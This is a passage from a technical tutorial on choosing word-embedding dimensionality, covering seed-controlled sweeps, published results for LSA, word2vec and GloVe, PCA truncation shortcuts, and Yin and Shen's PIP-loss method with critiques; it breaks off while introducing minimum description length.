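1. Fix the corpus, the vocabulary, the context window (how many neighbouring words count as context) and the training budget, so that only the dimension varies.
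2. Train each size several times with different random seeds. The seed sets the random starting values, so two runs of the same size end with slightly different vectors and scores.
3. Score every run on tests that resemble the intended use.
4. Take the smallest size whose average score is within the seed-to-seed variation of the best average.

Suppose three runs with 300 dimensions and different random seeds score 0.674, 0.678 and 0.682 on a word similarity test. Three runs with 200 dimensions score 0.671, 0.675 and 0.679, and three with 100 score 0.648, 0.652 and 0.656. The averages for 200 and 300 differ by 0.003, less than the spread of 0.008 between seeds, while the average for 100 is 0.026 below the average for 300. Under the rule, the choice is 200 dimensions, which take a third less memory than 300.

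Few of the published sweeps follow all four steps, and the missing ones affect how much their results can prove.

### A peak on 80 synonym questions

*A Solution to Plato's Problem* contains the sweep that first drew attention to 300 dimensions. Landauer and Dumais applied LSA to 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students, using a matrix with 60,768 words as rows and 30,473 article excerpts as columns. They tested the vectors on 80 synonym questions from TOEFL, an English exam for foreign applicants to American colleges. Each question gives a word and four possible synonyms, and the program chose the one with the highest cosine similarity to the word. The scores below are corrected for guessing, so random answers would score 0%.

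| Dimensions | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 13% |
| Around 300 | 45–53% |
| 30,473 (no reduction) | 16% |

The most successful runs, at about 300 dimensions, got 51.5 questions right before the correction. Applicants from non-English-speaking countries averaged 51.6.

To check that the rise and fall were real, Landauer and Dumais fitted one curve to the scores below 300 dimensions and another to those above. They left out the score at 300 because they had picked it as the peak. The upward and downward slopes were both very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0002). This is good evidence that, at least on this test, LSA can have too many dimensions as well as too few.

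The evidence for 300 in particular is much weaker. The range from 45% to 53% amounts to about five questions, and a different sample of 80 questions would typically change the score by about four questions. The curve also dipped at 200 dimensions for no known reason, though Landauer and Dumais noted that a tiny change in a cosine can flip an answer. They also acknowledged that trying many sizes and keeping the best takes some advantage of chance. Choosing the dimension on half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half avoids this.

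Training with extra seeds doesn't make up for a small test, since every run is tested on the same questions. A better check is to draw random samples of the questions, with repeats allowed, and see how often the larger size still scores higher.

### Larger vectors need more text and more training

A sweep on one corpus may give the wrong answer for another. Mikolov and colleagues showed this in the 2013 paper that introduced skip-gram, using the related method continuous bag of words (CBOW). They varied the dimension and the amount of news text together and measured the percentage of analogy questions answered correctly, limited to questions about the 30,000 most frequent words:

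| Dimensions | 24 million words | 98 million | 391 million | 783 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.4 | 18.6 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| 100 | 19.4 | 27.8 | 33.4 | 32.2 |
| 300 | 23.2 | 35.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| 600 | 24.0 | 36.5 | 46.6 | 50.4 |

Going from 300 to 600 dimensions added 0.8 points with 24 million words of text and 4.5 points with 783 million. At 100 dimensions, the last doubling of the text didn't help. Running the sweep on a small sample of the corpus saves time, but it will tend to favour a dimension that is too small for the full text.

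Doubling the training text increases computation about as much as doubling the dimension, so when computation is limited, one may have to choose between them. Increasing the dimension from 300 to 600 raised skip-gram's accuracy on the full analogy test from 49.2% to 55.5%, while doubling the text raised the 300-dimensional model's accuracy to 53.8%. Most of the gain from the larger dimension came on questions about meaning, where accuracy rose from 45.6% to 56.7%, compared with a rise from 52.2% to 54.5% on grammar questions.

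Training the 300-dimensional model for three passes through the text instead of one raised its score to 53.3%, which closed about two thirds of its gap to the 600-dimensional model. A sweep can therefore favour either size, depending on how long each one trains.

Pennington and colleagues made 100 passes over the counts for GloVe vectors with 300 or more dimensions and 50 for smaller ones. Carlson and colleagues switched from 50 passes to 100 at 200 dimensions, and they also changed the learning rate for their 50-dimensional vectors. Training larger models longer is reasonable, but then the dimension isn't the only thing that changes. Carlson and colleagues' score on the Google analogy test rose from 60.1% at 100 dimensions to 69.6% at 200, and some of that rise may be due to the extra passes. The fairest way to compare sizes is to train each one until its score on a separate set of questions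 stops improving.

Comparing sizes across papers is riskier still. Pennington and colleagues' results table lists a 1,000-dimensional skip-gram model at 65.6% on analogies and a 300-dimensional one at 69.1%, both trained on 6 billion words. Mikolov and colleagues trained the larger model on Google News, while Pennington and colleagues trained the smaller one on Wikipedia and newswire, with different settings. The gap in scores therefore doesn't prove that 1,000 dimensions are too many.

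People who can't train their own vectors can start from pretrained ones. The Stanford NLP Group distributes the 2014 GloVe vectors in 50, 100, 200 and 300 dimensions, all trained on the same corpus, and a set trained on 2 billion tweets in 25, 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. Each size comes in only one version, so users can't tell how much of a difference between sizes is due to the random seed.

### Tests that prefer different sizes

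The third step, scoring on tests that resemble the intended use, is the one that most changes the answer. Melamud, McClosky and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram vectors on about 10 billion words. They scored them on word similarity and synonym tests, and then used them in four language-processing programs. On the similarity and synonym tests, scores generally rose with the dimension and were close to their best at around 300. The programs didn't follow this pattern. For three of them, the best results with a single kind of context were:

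| Program | 50 dimensions | 200 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | 77.3 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Parsing the grammar of a sentence | 88.9 | 88.8 | not tested |
| Finding names | 93.3 | 92.8 | not tested |

The fourth program worked out which phrases refer to the same thing. It scored 62.3 at 50 dimensions, and Melamud and colleagues tested it only up to 100 dimensions.

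They suggested that the best size depends on the type of program and on how much labelled text it learns from. The design of the programs fits this. The first one's only information about a sentence was the average of its word vectors, so longer vectors gave it more to work with. The name finder used the vectors in addition to many other features. Its loss of half a point is small, but the average over all kinds of context also fell, from 93.1 to 92.4.

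The kind of context mattered too. Melamud and colleagues compared windows of 1, 5 and 10 words on each side with grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object, and with lists of words that could replace the target word in its sentence. The widest window worked best for recognising words on the same topic, such as "lion" and "zoo". Grammatical relations worked best for recognising words with a similar function, such as "lion" and "cat", and also worked well for the parser. A sweep that fixes the window at the start, as the first step requires, finds the best dimension only for that window.

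Using extra dimensions for a second kind of context can even work better than enlarging a single vector. Joining two 100-dimensional vectors from different contexts scored 89.1 on parsing and 93.1 on names, against 88.8 and 92.8 for the best single 200-dimensional vectors. At 50 dimensions, joining two 25-dimensional vectors did worse at judging sentences, scoring 74.3 against 77.3 for a single vector. Joining vectors helps once half the total dimension is nearly enough for the task.

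Melamud and colleagues cite two 2015 studies, by Schnabel and colleagues and by Tsvetkov and colleagues, which also found that similarity scores predicted results in real programs poorly. Yin and Shen found that the best size differs even among the standard tests of word vectors.

The same disagreement appears in Carlson and colleagues' GloVe vectors. Scores on two analogy tests and three similarity tests rose at every step from 50 to 300 dimensions, though some of the last gains were tiny. For example, the WordSim353 score rose from 0.480 to 0.486, but a different sample of 353 word pairs would typically move either score by about 0.04. For finding names in world news, the best size was 200 dimensions for the new vectors and 100 for the 2014 ones. For social media posts, the best sizes were 200 and 300, respectively. Carlson and colleagues trained one set of vectors per size, so we can't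 tell how many of the drops at larger sizes are due to chance.

In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the full procedure. They trained skip-gram vectors with 50, 100, 200 and 300 dimensions on nine versions of Wikipedia, with three seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 216 models. Each model was trained on five passes through the text. Some of the versions label every word with its part of speech, so "run" has one vector as a verb and another as a noun.

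On SimVerb-3500, which has 3,500 pairs of verbs, scores for embeddings trained on the full text rose by 0.018 to 0.026 between 200 and 300 dimensions, the largest size tested. Sizes above 300 are therefore worth trying for a user who cares about verbs. When Xue and colleagues kept only the verbs in the text, or only the verbs and adverbs, the same increase in size added only 0.004 to 0.008.

Their work also shows that a similarity test can miss damage to the vectors of rare words. In one compression experiment, they removed all the individual information about direction from the vector of every word that appeared fewer than 100 times, which was 86% of the table, and shortened some other vectors. The score on SimVerb-3500 fell only from 0.371 to 0.367, because that test consists mostly of frequent words. The score on a test of rarer nouns fell from 0.373 to 0.289. Someone who needs good vectors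 for technical terms or names could choose a dimension using SimVerb-3500 without noticing that the vectors for most of the vocabulary had become useless.

The safest way to choose a dimension is to test several on the task itself, although the results can vary randomly. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) used vectors learned from text to sort American urban areas into groups, and tried 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. With SVD and skip-gram, the quality of the grouping barely changed, and the study settled on 50. With CBOW, the quality rose and fell by a factor of two. This happened because several groupings were almost equally good and the sorting algorithm produced different ones in different runs, not because the dimension changed. With only one run per size, the variation would have looked like an effect of the dimension.

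When two intended tasks score best at different sizes, averaging their scores can't determine which size to choose. If memory allows, the larger size is usually the better compromise, provided that the task that scores best at the smaller size loses no more than its score varies between random seeds. Otherwise, it makes sense to train a separate embedding table for each task.

### Training once and removing components

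A fine-grained sweep is expensive. Wang (2019), in *Single Training Dimension Selection for Word Embedding with PCA*, proposed a shortcut that trains a single large model, with 1,000 dimensions for example, and shortens it step by step. After applying PCA, the program removes the weakest remaining component from the table E,

E ← E − e_i u_iᵀ

where u_i is the component's direction and e_i is the column of the words' coordinates along it. It scores the vectors on a word similarity or analogy test, removes the next component and continues until hardly any are left. The result is a score for every size from 1,000 downwards. The user picks the size with the best balance between score and memory, then trains a new model of that size.

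The idea is that the weak components carry little information but still add to every cosine. In Wang's 1,000-dimensional vectors, the variance dropped steeply over the first 100 components and then stayed almost level. The first component had 69 times the variance of the last.

Wang tested the method with skip-gram on two collections of Wikipedia text, Text8 and WikiText-103. For comparison, Wang trained a separate model at each of 22 sizes: 5, 25 and every multiple of 50 up to 1,000. Wang trained each model for 200 passes through the text and kept the version that did best on analogies. The table shows the difference between the sizes the two methods chose, and the scores (correlations multiplied by 100) of models trained at those sizes. "Rare words" is a similarity test for uncommon words.

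| Test | Corpus | Difference in dimension | Full sweep | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim353 | Text8 | 34 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
| WordSim353 | WikiText-103 | 18 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| Rare words | Text8 | 1 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Rare words | WikiText-103 | 10 | 38.4 | 38.3 |
| MTurk771 | Text8 | 65 | 56.4 | 52.9 |
| MTurk771 | WikiText-103 | 48 | 59.6 | 59.6 |

In five of the six cases, the two methods chose sizes at most 50 dimensions apart, the spacing of the sweep, and their scores were within 0.7 points. In the sixth, the shortcut scored 3.5 points lower. Starting from 500, 600, 700, 800 or 900 dimensions instead of 1,000 gave similar curves.

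The shortcut needs two training runs instead of 22, which is the basis for Wang's claim of about ten times fewer. On Text8, the full sweep took 22,801 minutes, while training the large model and running PCA took 1,746, about 13 times faster. This excludes the final retraining, but even if that took as long as the first run, the shortcut would still be more than six times as fast.

Wang points out that the time saved depends on how many sizes the sweep tests. If training time rises linearly with dimension, Wang's totals imply that a sweep of 50, 100, 200 and 300 dimensions would take about 2,500 minutes on Text8. The shortcut takes nearly as long, about 2,400 minutes if the final model has 200 dimensions, but it covers every size up to 1,000.

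### When truncation matches training

Wang's method assumes that a large model cut to 100 dimensions behaves like one trained with 100. This holds for SVD and for the simplified skip-gram model of Karkada and colleagues, because both put the strongest patterns first. Ordinary skip-gram weights word pairs unequally, so its best 100-dimensional solution is not necessarily part of its best 300-dimensional one.

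Xue and colleagues made the direct comparison with their tagged vectors. These are the scores for a window of one word:

| Vectors | SimVerb-3500 | SimLex999 nouns | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with 300 dimensions | 0.371 | 0.469 | 0.733 |
| Trained with 100 | 0.303 | 0.423 | 0.709 |
| Cut from 300 to 100 by PCA | 0.289 | 0.374 | 0.651 |

The truncated vectors did worse on all three tests. This was partly because this version of PCA weighted each word by how often it occurs in the text, whereas PCA normally counts each word once. With normal PCA, the truncated vectors scored 0.406 on the nouns, only 0.017 below the vectors trained with 100 dimensions.

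Truncated vectors can also outperform vectors trained with fewer dimensions. When Xue and colleagues ran a separate frequency-weighted PCA for each part of speech, the truncated vectors scored 0.339 on the verbs and 0.431 on the nouns, both higher than the scores of vectors trained with 100 dimensions. The result therefore depends on the truncation method as well as the model.

Truncated vectors can be used to choose a dimension even if they score worse than trained ones, as long as both curves level off at the same size. If truncation lowers scores more at small sizes, its curve keeps rising after the trained curve has flattened, and the chosen dimension will be larger than necessary. One can check for this by training models at the chosen size and at half that size, with a few seeds for each. If the smaller models score about as well, the chosen dimension was too large.

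## Choosing the dimension by weighing lost signal against noise

A sweep finds a good dimension by training and testing many models. Yin and Shen proposed calculating one from the corpus without training any. They start from the fact that a corpus is only a sample of the language. Its association table, M̃, equals the table M that an endless corpus would give, plus random errors Z:

M̃ = M + Z

Applying SVD to M and keeping all d of its patterns would produce what Yin and Shen call the oracle embedding, E. Nobody can compute E, because that would require an endless corpus. The trained embedding, Ê, comes from M̃ and keeps only the k strongest patterns. The best dimension is the k that brings Ê closest to E. If k is too small, Ê lacks real patterns, and if k is too large, the errors distort it.

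### Comparing embeddings through their inner products

Finding the closest embedding requires a measure of distance. Subtracting one set of vectors from the other is unsuitable because the two sets may have different dimensions, and because rotating one set would change the result without changing the similarities between its vectors. *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings* (Yin, 2018), a longer version of the same work, illustrates the second problem with two runs of word2vec on the same text. The two sets of vectors look different at first when plotted, but one is roughly a rotated copy of the other.

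Yin and Shen compare inner products instead. The matrix EEᵀ has a row and a column for every word, and each cell holds the inner product of two word vectors. The pairwise inner product loss, or PIP loss, is the size of the difference between two such matrices:

‖EEᵀ − ÊÊᵀ‖ = √ Σᵢⱼ ( vᵢ · vⱼ − v̂ᵢ · v̂ⱼ )²

Here vᵢ and v̂ᵢ are the vectors of word i in the two embeddings. A rotation multiplies E by a matrix R for which RRᵀ is the identity, so (ER)(ER)ᵀ = E RRᵀ Eᵀ = EEᵀ, and the loss stays the same. The two embeddings can also differ in dimension, since EEᵀ has one row and one column per word whatever the dimension of E.

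The toy vectors for "cat" and "dog" show how the PIP loss is calculated. With α = 1 and k = 2, both are (2.83, 0), so each vector's inner product with itself and with the other is 8. With k = 3, they are (2.83, 0, 1.41) and (2.83, 0, −1.41), so each vector's inner product with itself rises to 10 and their inner product with each other falls to 6. Four cells of the matrix (cat-cat, dog-dog, cat-dog and dog-cat) have changed by 2, so the PIP loss between the two embeddings is √(4 × 2²) = 4.

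Cosine similarities and analogies depend only on inner products, so two embeddings with a PIP loss of zero between them get identical scores on the standard tests. It is less clear how well a loss above zero predicts the difference in scores.

### The cost of keeping or dropping a pattern

The mathematics is simplest when α = 0, where all patterns count equally. The columns of E then have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, and so do those of Ê. Multiplying out the square of the loss gives

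‖EEᵀ − ÊÊᵀ‖² = d + k − 2‖EᵀÊ‖²

The term ‖EᵀÊ‖² measures how much of the k trained directions lies within the space of the d real patterns. If they lay entirely inside it, the term would equal k. Write E^⊥ for all the directions at right angles to the real patterns, so that ‖ÊᵀE^⊥‖² is the part that lies outside. The two parts add up to k, and therefore

‖EEᵀ − ÊÊᵀ‖² = (d − k) + 2‖ÊᵀE^⊥‖²

This equation holds exactly for any k up to d. The first term measures lost signal, adding 1 for every real pattern that the embedding leaves out. The second term measures the error from noise, which tilts the trained directions away from the real ones.

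Weak patterns tilt more than strong ones. Suppose a table contains one real pattern of strength λ and one empty direction, and an error of size σ connects the two. The strongest pattern in this table points slightly away from the real one, by about σ/λ. With σ = 0.1, the tilt is 0.01 for a pattern of strength 10 and 0.1 for a pattern of strength 1. A vocabulary of n words has n − d empty directions, and the squares of the tilts into all of them add up. The square of Yin and Shen's bound on the expected loss is therefore

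(d − k) + 2σ²(n − d) · Σ 1/λᵢ², summed over the k patterns kept

Suppose there are four real patterns, with strengths 10, 5, 2 and 1, and 100 empty directions. With σ = 0.1, the factor in front of the sum is 2.

| k | Lost signal | Noise (σ = 0.1) | Total (σ = 0.1) | Total (σ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 3.02 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 3.40 |
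| 4 | 0 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 10.40 |

The best dimension is 3. The fourth pattern is real, but leaving it out adds only 1 to the error, while the noise that comes with including it adds 2. Doubling σ to 0.2 quadruples the error from noise, and the best dimension falls to 2. In general, a pattern is worth keeping if its strength exceeds σ√(2(n − d)), which is 1.41 in the first case and 2.83 in the second.

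The formula's last figure in the table, 10.4, is too high. By the exact equation, the squared loss can't exceed d + k, which is 8 when k = 4. The formula assumes that the tilts are small, which isn't true for patterns that the noise overwhelms.

### Three sources of loss in the general case

When α is above 0, a pattern of strength λ enters the inner products with a weight of λ^2α, so strong patterns count for more. Yin and Shen bound the loss by the sum of three terms:

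- **Lost patterns.** This term is √Σ λᵢ^4α, summed over the real patterns that the embedding leaves out. It falls as k grows.
- **Wrong strengths.** Noise changes the singular values, so the patterns that remain have slightly wrong weights. This term grows with k.
- **Wrong directions.** Noise also tilts the patterns, as it does when α = 0. The tilt is worst between patterns of similar strength. If two patterns are equally strong, every blend of them is too, and a tiny error decides which blend SVD finds. This term also grows with k.

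On average, the second and third terms depend only on the strengths of the real patterns and the size of the noise, so one can estimate the best dimension without knowing what any pattern means or which words belong to it.

The sum of three separate upper bounds can be far above the actual loss, and the k that minimises the sum may not minimise the loss. Yin acknowledges that the general bound is looser than the exact result for α = 0, where the general bound becomes √(d − k) + √2‖ÊᵀE^⊥‖. In the example with σ = 0.1, this bound is 1.77 for k = 3 and 1.61 for k = 4, so minimising it would give four dimensions instead of three.

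### Estimating the signal and the noise

Because of this looseness, it is safer to simulate the loss than to minimise the bound, and Yin and Shen found simulation more accurate in practice. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the association table that matches the training method: positive PMI for LSA, PMI for skip-gram, or the logarithms of the counts for GloVe.
2. Split the corpus at random into two halves and compute a table from each, M̃₁ and M̃₂. Half a corpus gives errors with twice the variance, so the difference between the halves has four times the variance of the errors in the full table. The noise estimate is therefore half the typical difference, σ = ‖M̃₁ − M̃₂‖ / (2√(mn)), for tables with m rows and n columns.
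3. Subtract 2σ√n from every singular value of the full table, and replace negative results with 0. The remaining values are the estimated strengths of the real patterns.
4. Build an artificial clean table with these strengths and random directions, and add random noise of size σ to make a noisy copy. Compute the PIP loss between the clean table's embedding and the noisy table's embedding at every k.
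5. Choose the k with the smallest loss.

Random directions are good enough in step 4 because rotation doesn't change the PIP loss and the noise has no preferred direction. One decomposition of the noisy table is enough for every k. On Yin's server, the whole procedure took 42 minutes for skip-gram on the Text8 corpus, compared with 2.5 days for a sweep of sizes up to 400. The procedure saved less time for LSA, taking 1.2 hours compared with 1.7 for the sweep, because a single SVD already provides the vectors for every size.

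The subtraction in step 3 is questionable. The largest singular value of a square table of pure noise is about 2σ√n, so anything below that could be noise, but noise doesn't raise every singular value by that amount. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, studied how to recover a large table with few real patterns from a noisy copy. In units of σ√n, a real pattern of strength x that stands out from the noise appears with a strength of about x + 1/x. A pattern of strength 3 therefore appears as about 3.33, and subtracting 2 leaves only 1.33. Yin and Shen credit their formula to Sourav Chatterjee, but Gavish and Donoho describe his rule as keeping singular values above 2.02 unchanged and discarding the rest.

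Gavish and Donoho proved that the best cutoff for the measured strength is 4/√3, or about 2.31, which corresponds to a true strength of √3, or about 1.73. Patterns slightly below this cutoff are real and may be visible above the noise, but their directions are so inaccurate that including them makes the result worse. The fourth pattern in the example was excluded for the same reason.

Their cutoff can also be used to estimate how much the subtraction matters. When α = 0.5 and the table is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, EEᵀ is the clean table, so the PIP loss is exactly the error that Gavish and Donoho minimise. The simulation would then keep the patterns whose estimated strength is above 1.73. Because of the subtraction, their true strength is above about 3.4. The procedure therefore tends to choose too few dimensions, even if all its assumptions about noise hold.

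### Predictions and test results on Text8

Yin and Shen tried the method on Text8 and compared the calculated dimensions with the ones that scored best on three tests:

| Method | Calculated best | 5% interval | 10% interval | WordSim353 | MTurk771 | Google analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 129 | 67–218 | 48–269 | 56 | 102 | 220 |
| GloVe | 719 | 290–1,286 | 160–1,663 | 220 | 860 | 560 |

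The method correctly predicted that GloVe needs more dimensions than skip-gram on this corpus, which held on all three tests. It predicted this because Yin's noise estimate is higher for skip-gram's PMI table (0.351) than for GloVe's table of log-counts (0.14), while the signals are similar in strength. The calculated dimensions were also closer to the best ones than the customary 300. For skip-gram, the calculated 129 is on average 64 dimensions away from the three best sizes, and 300 is 174 away. For GloVe, the average distance is 266 for the calculated dimension and 300 for the customary one, so the method did only slightly better.

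No single dimension could have matched all three tests, since the best size for skip-gram on analogies was about four times the best size on WordSim353. Yin and Shen argue that the results agree with the theory because every best size lies within the 5% or 10% interval. However, these intervals are wide, and their names are misleading. The 5% interval contains every dimension whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most 5% of the gap between the minimum and the loss of a one-dimensional embedding. If the minimum is 100 and a one-dimensional embedding has a loss of 500, the interval includes every dimension with a loss up to 120, which is 20% above the minimum. A one-dimensional embedding is nearly useless, so it is easy for other dimensions to come much closer to the optimum.

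For LSA, Yin and Shen repeated the calculation with five values of α:

| α | Calculated best | 5% interval | WordSim353 | MTurk771 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 214 | 164–289 | 127 | 116 |
| 0.25 | 138 | 95–190 | 146 | 116 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 61–177 | 146 | 116 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 39–206 | 155 | 176 |
| 1 | 82 | 23–426 | 365 | 282 |

Both best sizes lie within the 5% interval except at α = 0. As α rises from 0 to 1, the calculated dimension falls from 214 to 82, but the best size rises from 127 to 365 on WordSim353 and from 116 to 282 on MTurk771. The results still count as agreement because the interval at α = 1 runs from 23 to 426.

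Chance may explain some of the mismatches. When scores hardly change with the dimension, a few word pairs can move the peak a long way. But then the peaks that did match the predictions are weak evidence too. The score lost by using the calculated dimension would be a better measure than the distance between the predicted and observed peaks.

The method also came close for documents. Yin applied it with α = 0.5 to vectors for short texts and calculated a best dimension of 144, while the dimension that best matched human ratings of similarity was 164.

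For a Wikipedia corpus of more than two billion tokens, using the 10,000 most frequent words, Yin predicted a best dimension of 391 for skip-gram and 255 for GloVe. Skip-gram's dimension is higher than on Text8, as one would expect from a larger corpus with less noise. GloVe's is far lower than its 719 on Text8, which conflicts with Yin's rule of thumb that larger corpora call for more dimensions. Yin suggests that more varied text can add noise and lower the best dimension, but that doesn't explain why skip-gram's rose. Yin reports no test scores for vectors of these sizes.

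### Why too many dimensions do little harm

In Yin and Shen's experiments, skip-gram with 10,000 dimensions still reached 80 to 90% of its best scores on the two similarity tests and the analogy test, even though very long vectors should perform badly if noise makes weak patterns harmful. GloVe was similarly robust.

They explain this through α. A pattern of strength λ enters the inner products with weight λ^(2α), so a noise pattern of strength 1 counts as much as a real pattern of strength 10 when α = 0, a tenth as much when α = 0.5, and a hundredth as much when α = 1. This is why the third toy pattern lowered the cosine of "cat" and "dog" to 0 when α = 0, but only to 0.6 when α = 1. If that pattern had come from noise, it would have done far more damage with α = 0.

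In Yin and Shen's formal argument, the noise terms in the bound grow at a rate proportional to λ^(2α−1) as the embedding adds weaker patterns, where λ is the strength of the newest pattern. For a pattern of strength 0.01, this factor is 100 if α = 0, 10 if α = 0.25, 1 if α = 0.5 and 0.01 if α = 1. When α is below 0.5, the factor grows without limit as the patterns get weaker. In their LSA tests, scores at large dimensions fell more for small values of α, as expected.

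To apply this to skip-gram and GloVe, Yin and Shen assume that both divide the strength of each pattern evenly between the word vectors and the context vectors, which corresponds to α = 0.5. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that the training objective doesn't require this. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving the first coordinate of every context vector leaves every inner product between a word and a context unchanged, so the fit to the corpus is just as good, but the similarities between words change. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but doubling their first coordinates gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

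This freedom is much larger than the freedom to rotate. Carrington and colleagues show that any invertible linear change to the word vectors gives an equally good solution if the context vectors change to match. Even after setting aside rotations and overall scaling, 300-dimensional vectors have 45,149 such degrees of freedom, and varying α covers only one of them. Under the PIP loss, these equally good solutions count as different embeddings. The skip-gram objective alone doesn't determine α, so if skip-gram does behave as if α = 0.5, this must come from how training starts and proceeds.

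The order in which training learns patterns may also protect long vectors from noise. Karkada and colleagues' simplified model learns the strongest patterns first, so training may stop before a model with 10,000 dimensions has fitted the weakest ones. In that case much of the noise never enters the vectors, whatever α is. Yin and Shen's experiment can't separate this explanation from theirs, because they didn't vary α for skip-gram.

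Without noise, surplus dimensions would be harmless. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* proves this for a model in which every document is a mixture of K topics. In this model, the noise-free table of co-occurrence ratios has K − 1 patterns after subtracting 1 from every cell. An embedding that reproduces this table with more than K − 1 dimensions has the same distances between words as one with K − 1, because a rotation can set all the surplus coordinates to zero. In a real corpus, noise fills those coordinates with errors.

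Even so, 80 to 90% of the best score is a noticeable loss, and long vectors take up a lot of memory. With 10,000 dimensions, a table the size of Google's would need 120 gigabytes instead of 3.6. Yin concludes that a slightly too large dimension is safe when α is at least 0.5, but that choosing carefully is still worthwhile.

### Noise in word counts

The method assumes that errors in the cells of the association table are independent and have the same typical size. Neither is true of word counts. A count expected to be N typically varies by about √N, so its logarithm varies by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for a pair expected 100 times and 0.01 for a pair expected 10,000 times. A single σ for the whole table is therefore too large for frequent pairs and too small for many rare ones.

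The errors also depend on one another. If a corpus happens to include a long article about kittens, the counts for "cat" with "kitten", "kitten" with "paw" and "cat" with "paw" all rise together. Such an error looks like a real pattern, and subtracting the same amount from every singular value won't remove it. Comparing two halves of the corpus may not reveal it either. If the split assigns sentences at random, each half contains about half of the article, and its effect cancels out. Splitting by whole documents avoids this, but still gives only one average figure for the error.

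The simulation also weights pairs differently from skip-gram. It decomposes a table in which every cell counts equally, while skip-gram gives frequent pairs more weight. The calculated dimension is therefore best for a simplified version of skip-gram.

### Whether a smaller PIP loss means better vectors

May, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Downstream Performance of Compressed Word Embeddings*, tested how well the PIP loss predicts the performance of programs that use word embeddings. They compressed 300-dimensional GloVe and fastText vectors in several ways, including lowering the dimension and rounding the numbers. For each compressed version, they computed the PIP loss relative to the original vectors and measured performance in programs that answer questions about a passage or judge the sentiment of a sentence.

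The rank correlation between the PIP loss and performance was only 0.25 to 0.49 in absolute value. When May and colleagues used the loss to choose the better of two compressed versions, they chose the worse one in 32 to 40% of cases, while random guessing would be wrong half the time. In one comparison, GloVe vectors rounded to take up 1/32 of their original memory had a PIP loss more than 1.3 times as high as vectors cut to a sixth of their original dimension, yet scored over 2.5 points higher on question answering.

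Another measure, which they call the eigenspace overlap score, did much better, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 and wrong choices in 11 to 20% of cases. It is

‖UᵀŨ‖² / max(d, k)

where U and Ũ hold the directions of the original and compressed patterns, without their strengths, and d and k are the two dimensions. The numerator is the same quantity as ‖EᵀÊ‖² in the exact formula for α = 0. In effect, the better measure is a rescaled version of the PIP loss with all patterns counted equally.

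May and colleagues explain why the strengths matter so little. A linear model that takes word vectors as input can multiply each direction by any factor, so it can use a weak pattern as easily as a strong one, though it can't recover a missing one. Cosine similarity doesn't rescale directions, so the strengths do matter for similarity tests.

These experiments compared kinds of compression and used a set of trained vectors as the reference, not an ideal embedding, so they don't directly test the choice of dimension for a single training method. But they suggest that the dimension with the smallest PIP loss at α = 0.5 may be too small for a program that learns its own weights. Weak patterns contribute little to this loss, but such a program could still use them.

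### 24 dimensions for Toki Pona

Huang and Wu (2026), in *Examining the Limits of Word2Vec with Toki Pona*, used Yin and Shen's method for a language with very few words. Toki Pona, which Sonja Lang created in 2001, has about 130 core words, many with broad meanings. For example, "tomo" can mean a room or a vehicle. Huang and Wu wanted to know whether skip-gram could learn meanings from so small a vocabulary, so they collected 1.42 million sentences, with 7.95 million tokens, from an online community of speakers. The method gave a dimension of 24, which they used for two models. They trained one on all the sentences and the other only on those without names, loanwords or other words from outside the core vocabulary.

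They sorted 108 words into 27 categories, such as animals and colours. Some words belong to more than one category, so there were 125 assignments in total. For each category, they averaged the vectors of its words. An assignment counted as a success if the word's cosine with the category's average was more than one standard deviation above the word's mean cosine with all 27 averages. Both models succeeded on 124 of the 125 assignments.

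The test was easier than this result suggests, because each average included the word being tested. The category for medicine has only one word, so its cosine with the average is always 1. Three other categories have two words each, and even two unrelated words, with vectors at right angles, would each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average. Leaving the tested word out of the average would have made the test fairer.

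Huang and Wu also clustered the words without using the category labels. They scored the clusters by silhouette, which measures, from −1 to 1, how much closer words are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The two models scored 0.261 and 0.267, compared with an average of 0.166 for random vectors, and animals and colours formed clusters of their own. These results are better evidence that 24 dimensions can capture some of the meanings in Toki Pona.

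Huang and Wu trained only 24-dimensional embeddings, so their results aren't evidence that 24 is the best dimension. There are only about 17,000 possible pairs of core words, and in a corpus of this size each pair occurs more than a thousand times on average. The noise should therefore be low for most pairs, and more than 24 patterns may be reliable enough to keep. Models this small train quickly, so comparing 24 with 10, 50 and 100 dimensions would take little extra work.

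## Choosing the dimension by code length and other corpus criteria

The PIP loss needs no human ratings, which is useful because most data come without any. People also train skip-gram on medical data and shopping records, for which nobody has written analogy questions. Huang and Wu ruled out analogies even for a language, Toki Pona, because its words generally lack the necessary parallels. Several other methods choose a dimension from the corpus alone, mostly by measuring how well a model of each size predicts which words occur together.

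### Paying for flexibility in bits

An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best model is the one that gives the shortest code for the data. Counting only the fit would favour the largest model, since extra parameters can fit chance patterns too. The code therefore includes a charge for flexibility. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe several ways to set this charge and call normalised maximum likelihood (NML) perhaps the most fundamental:

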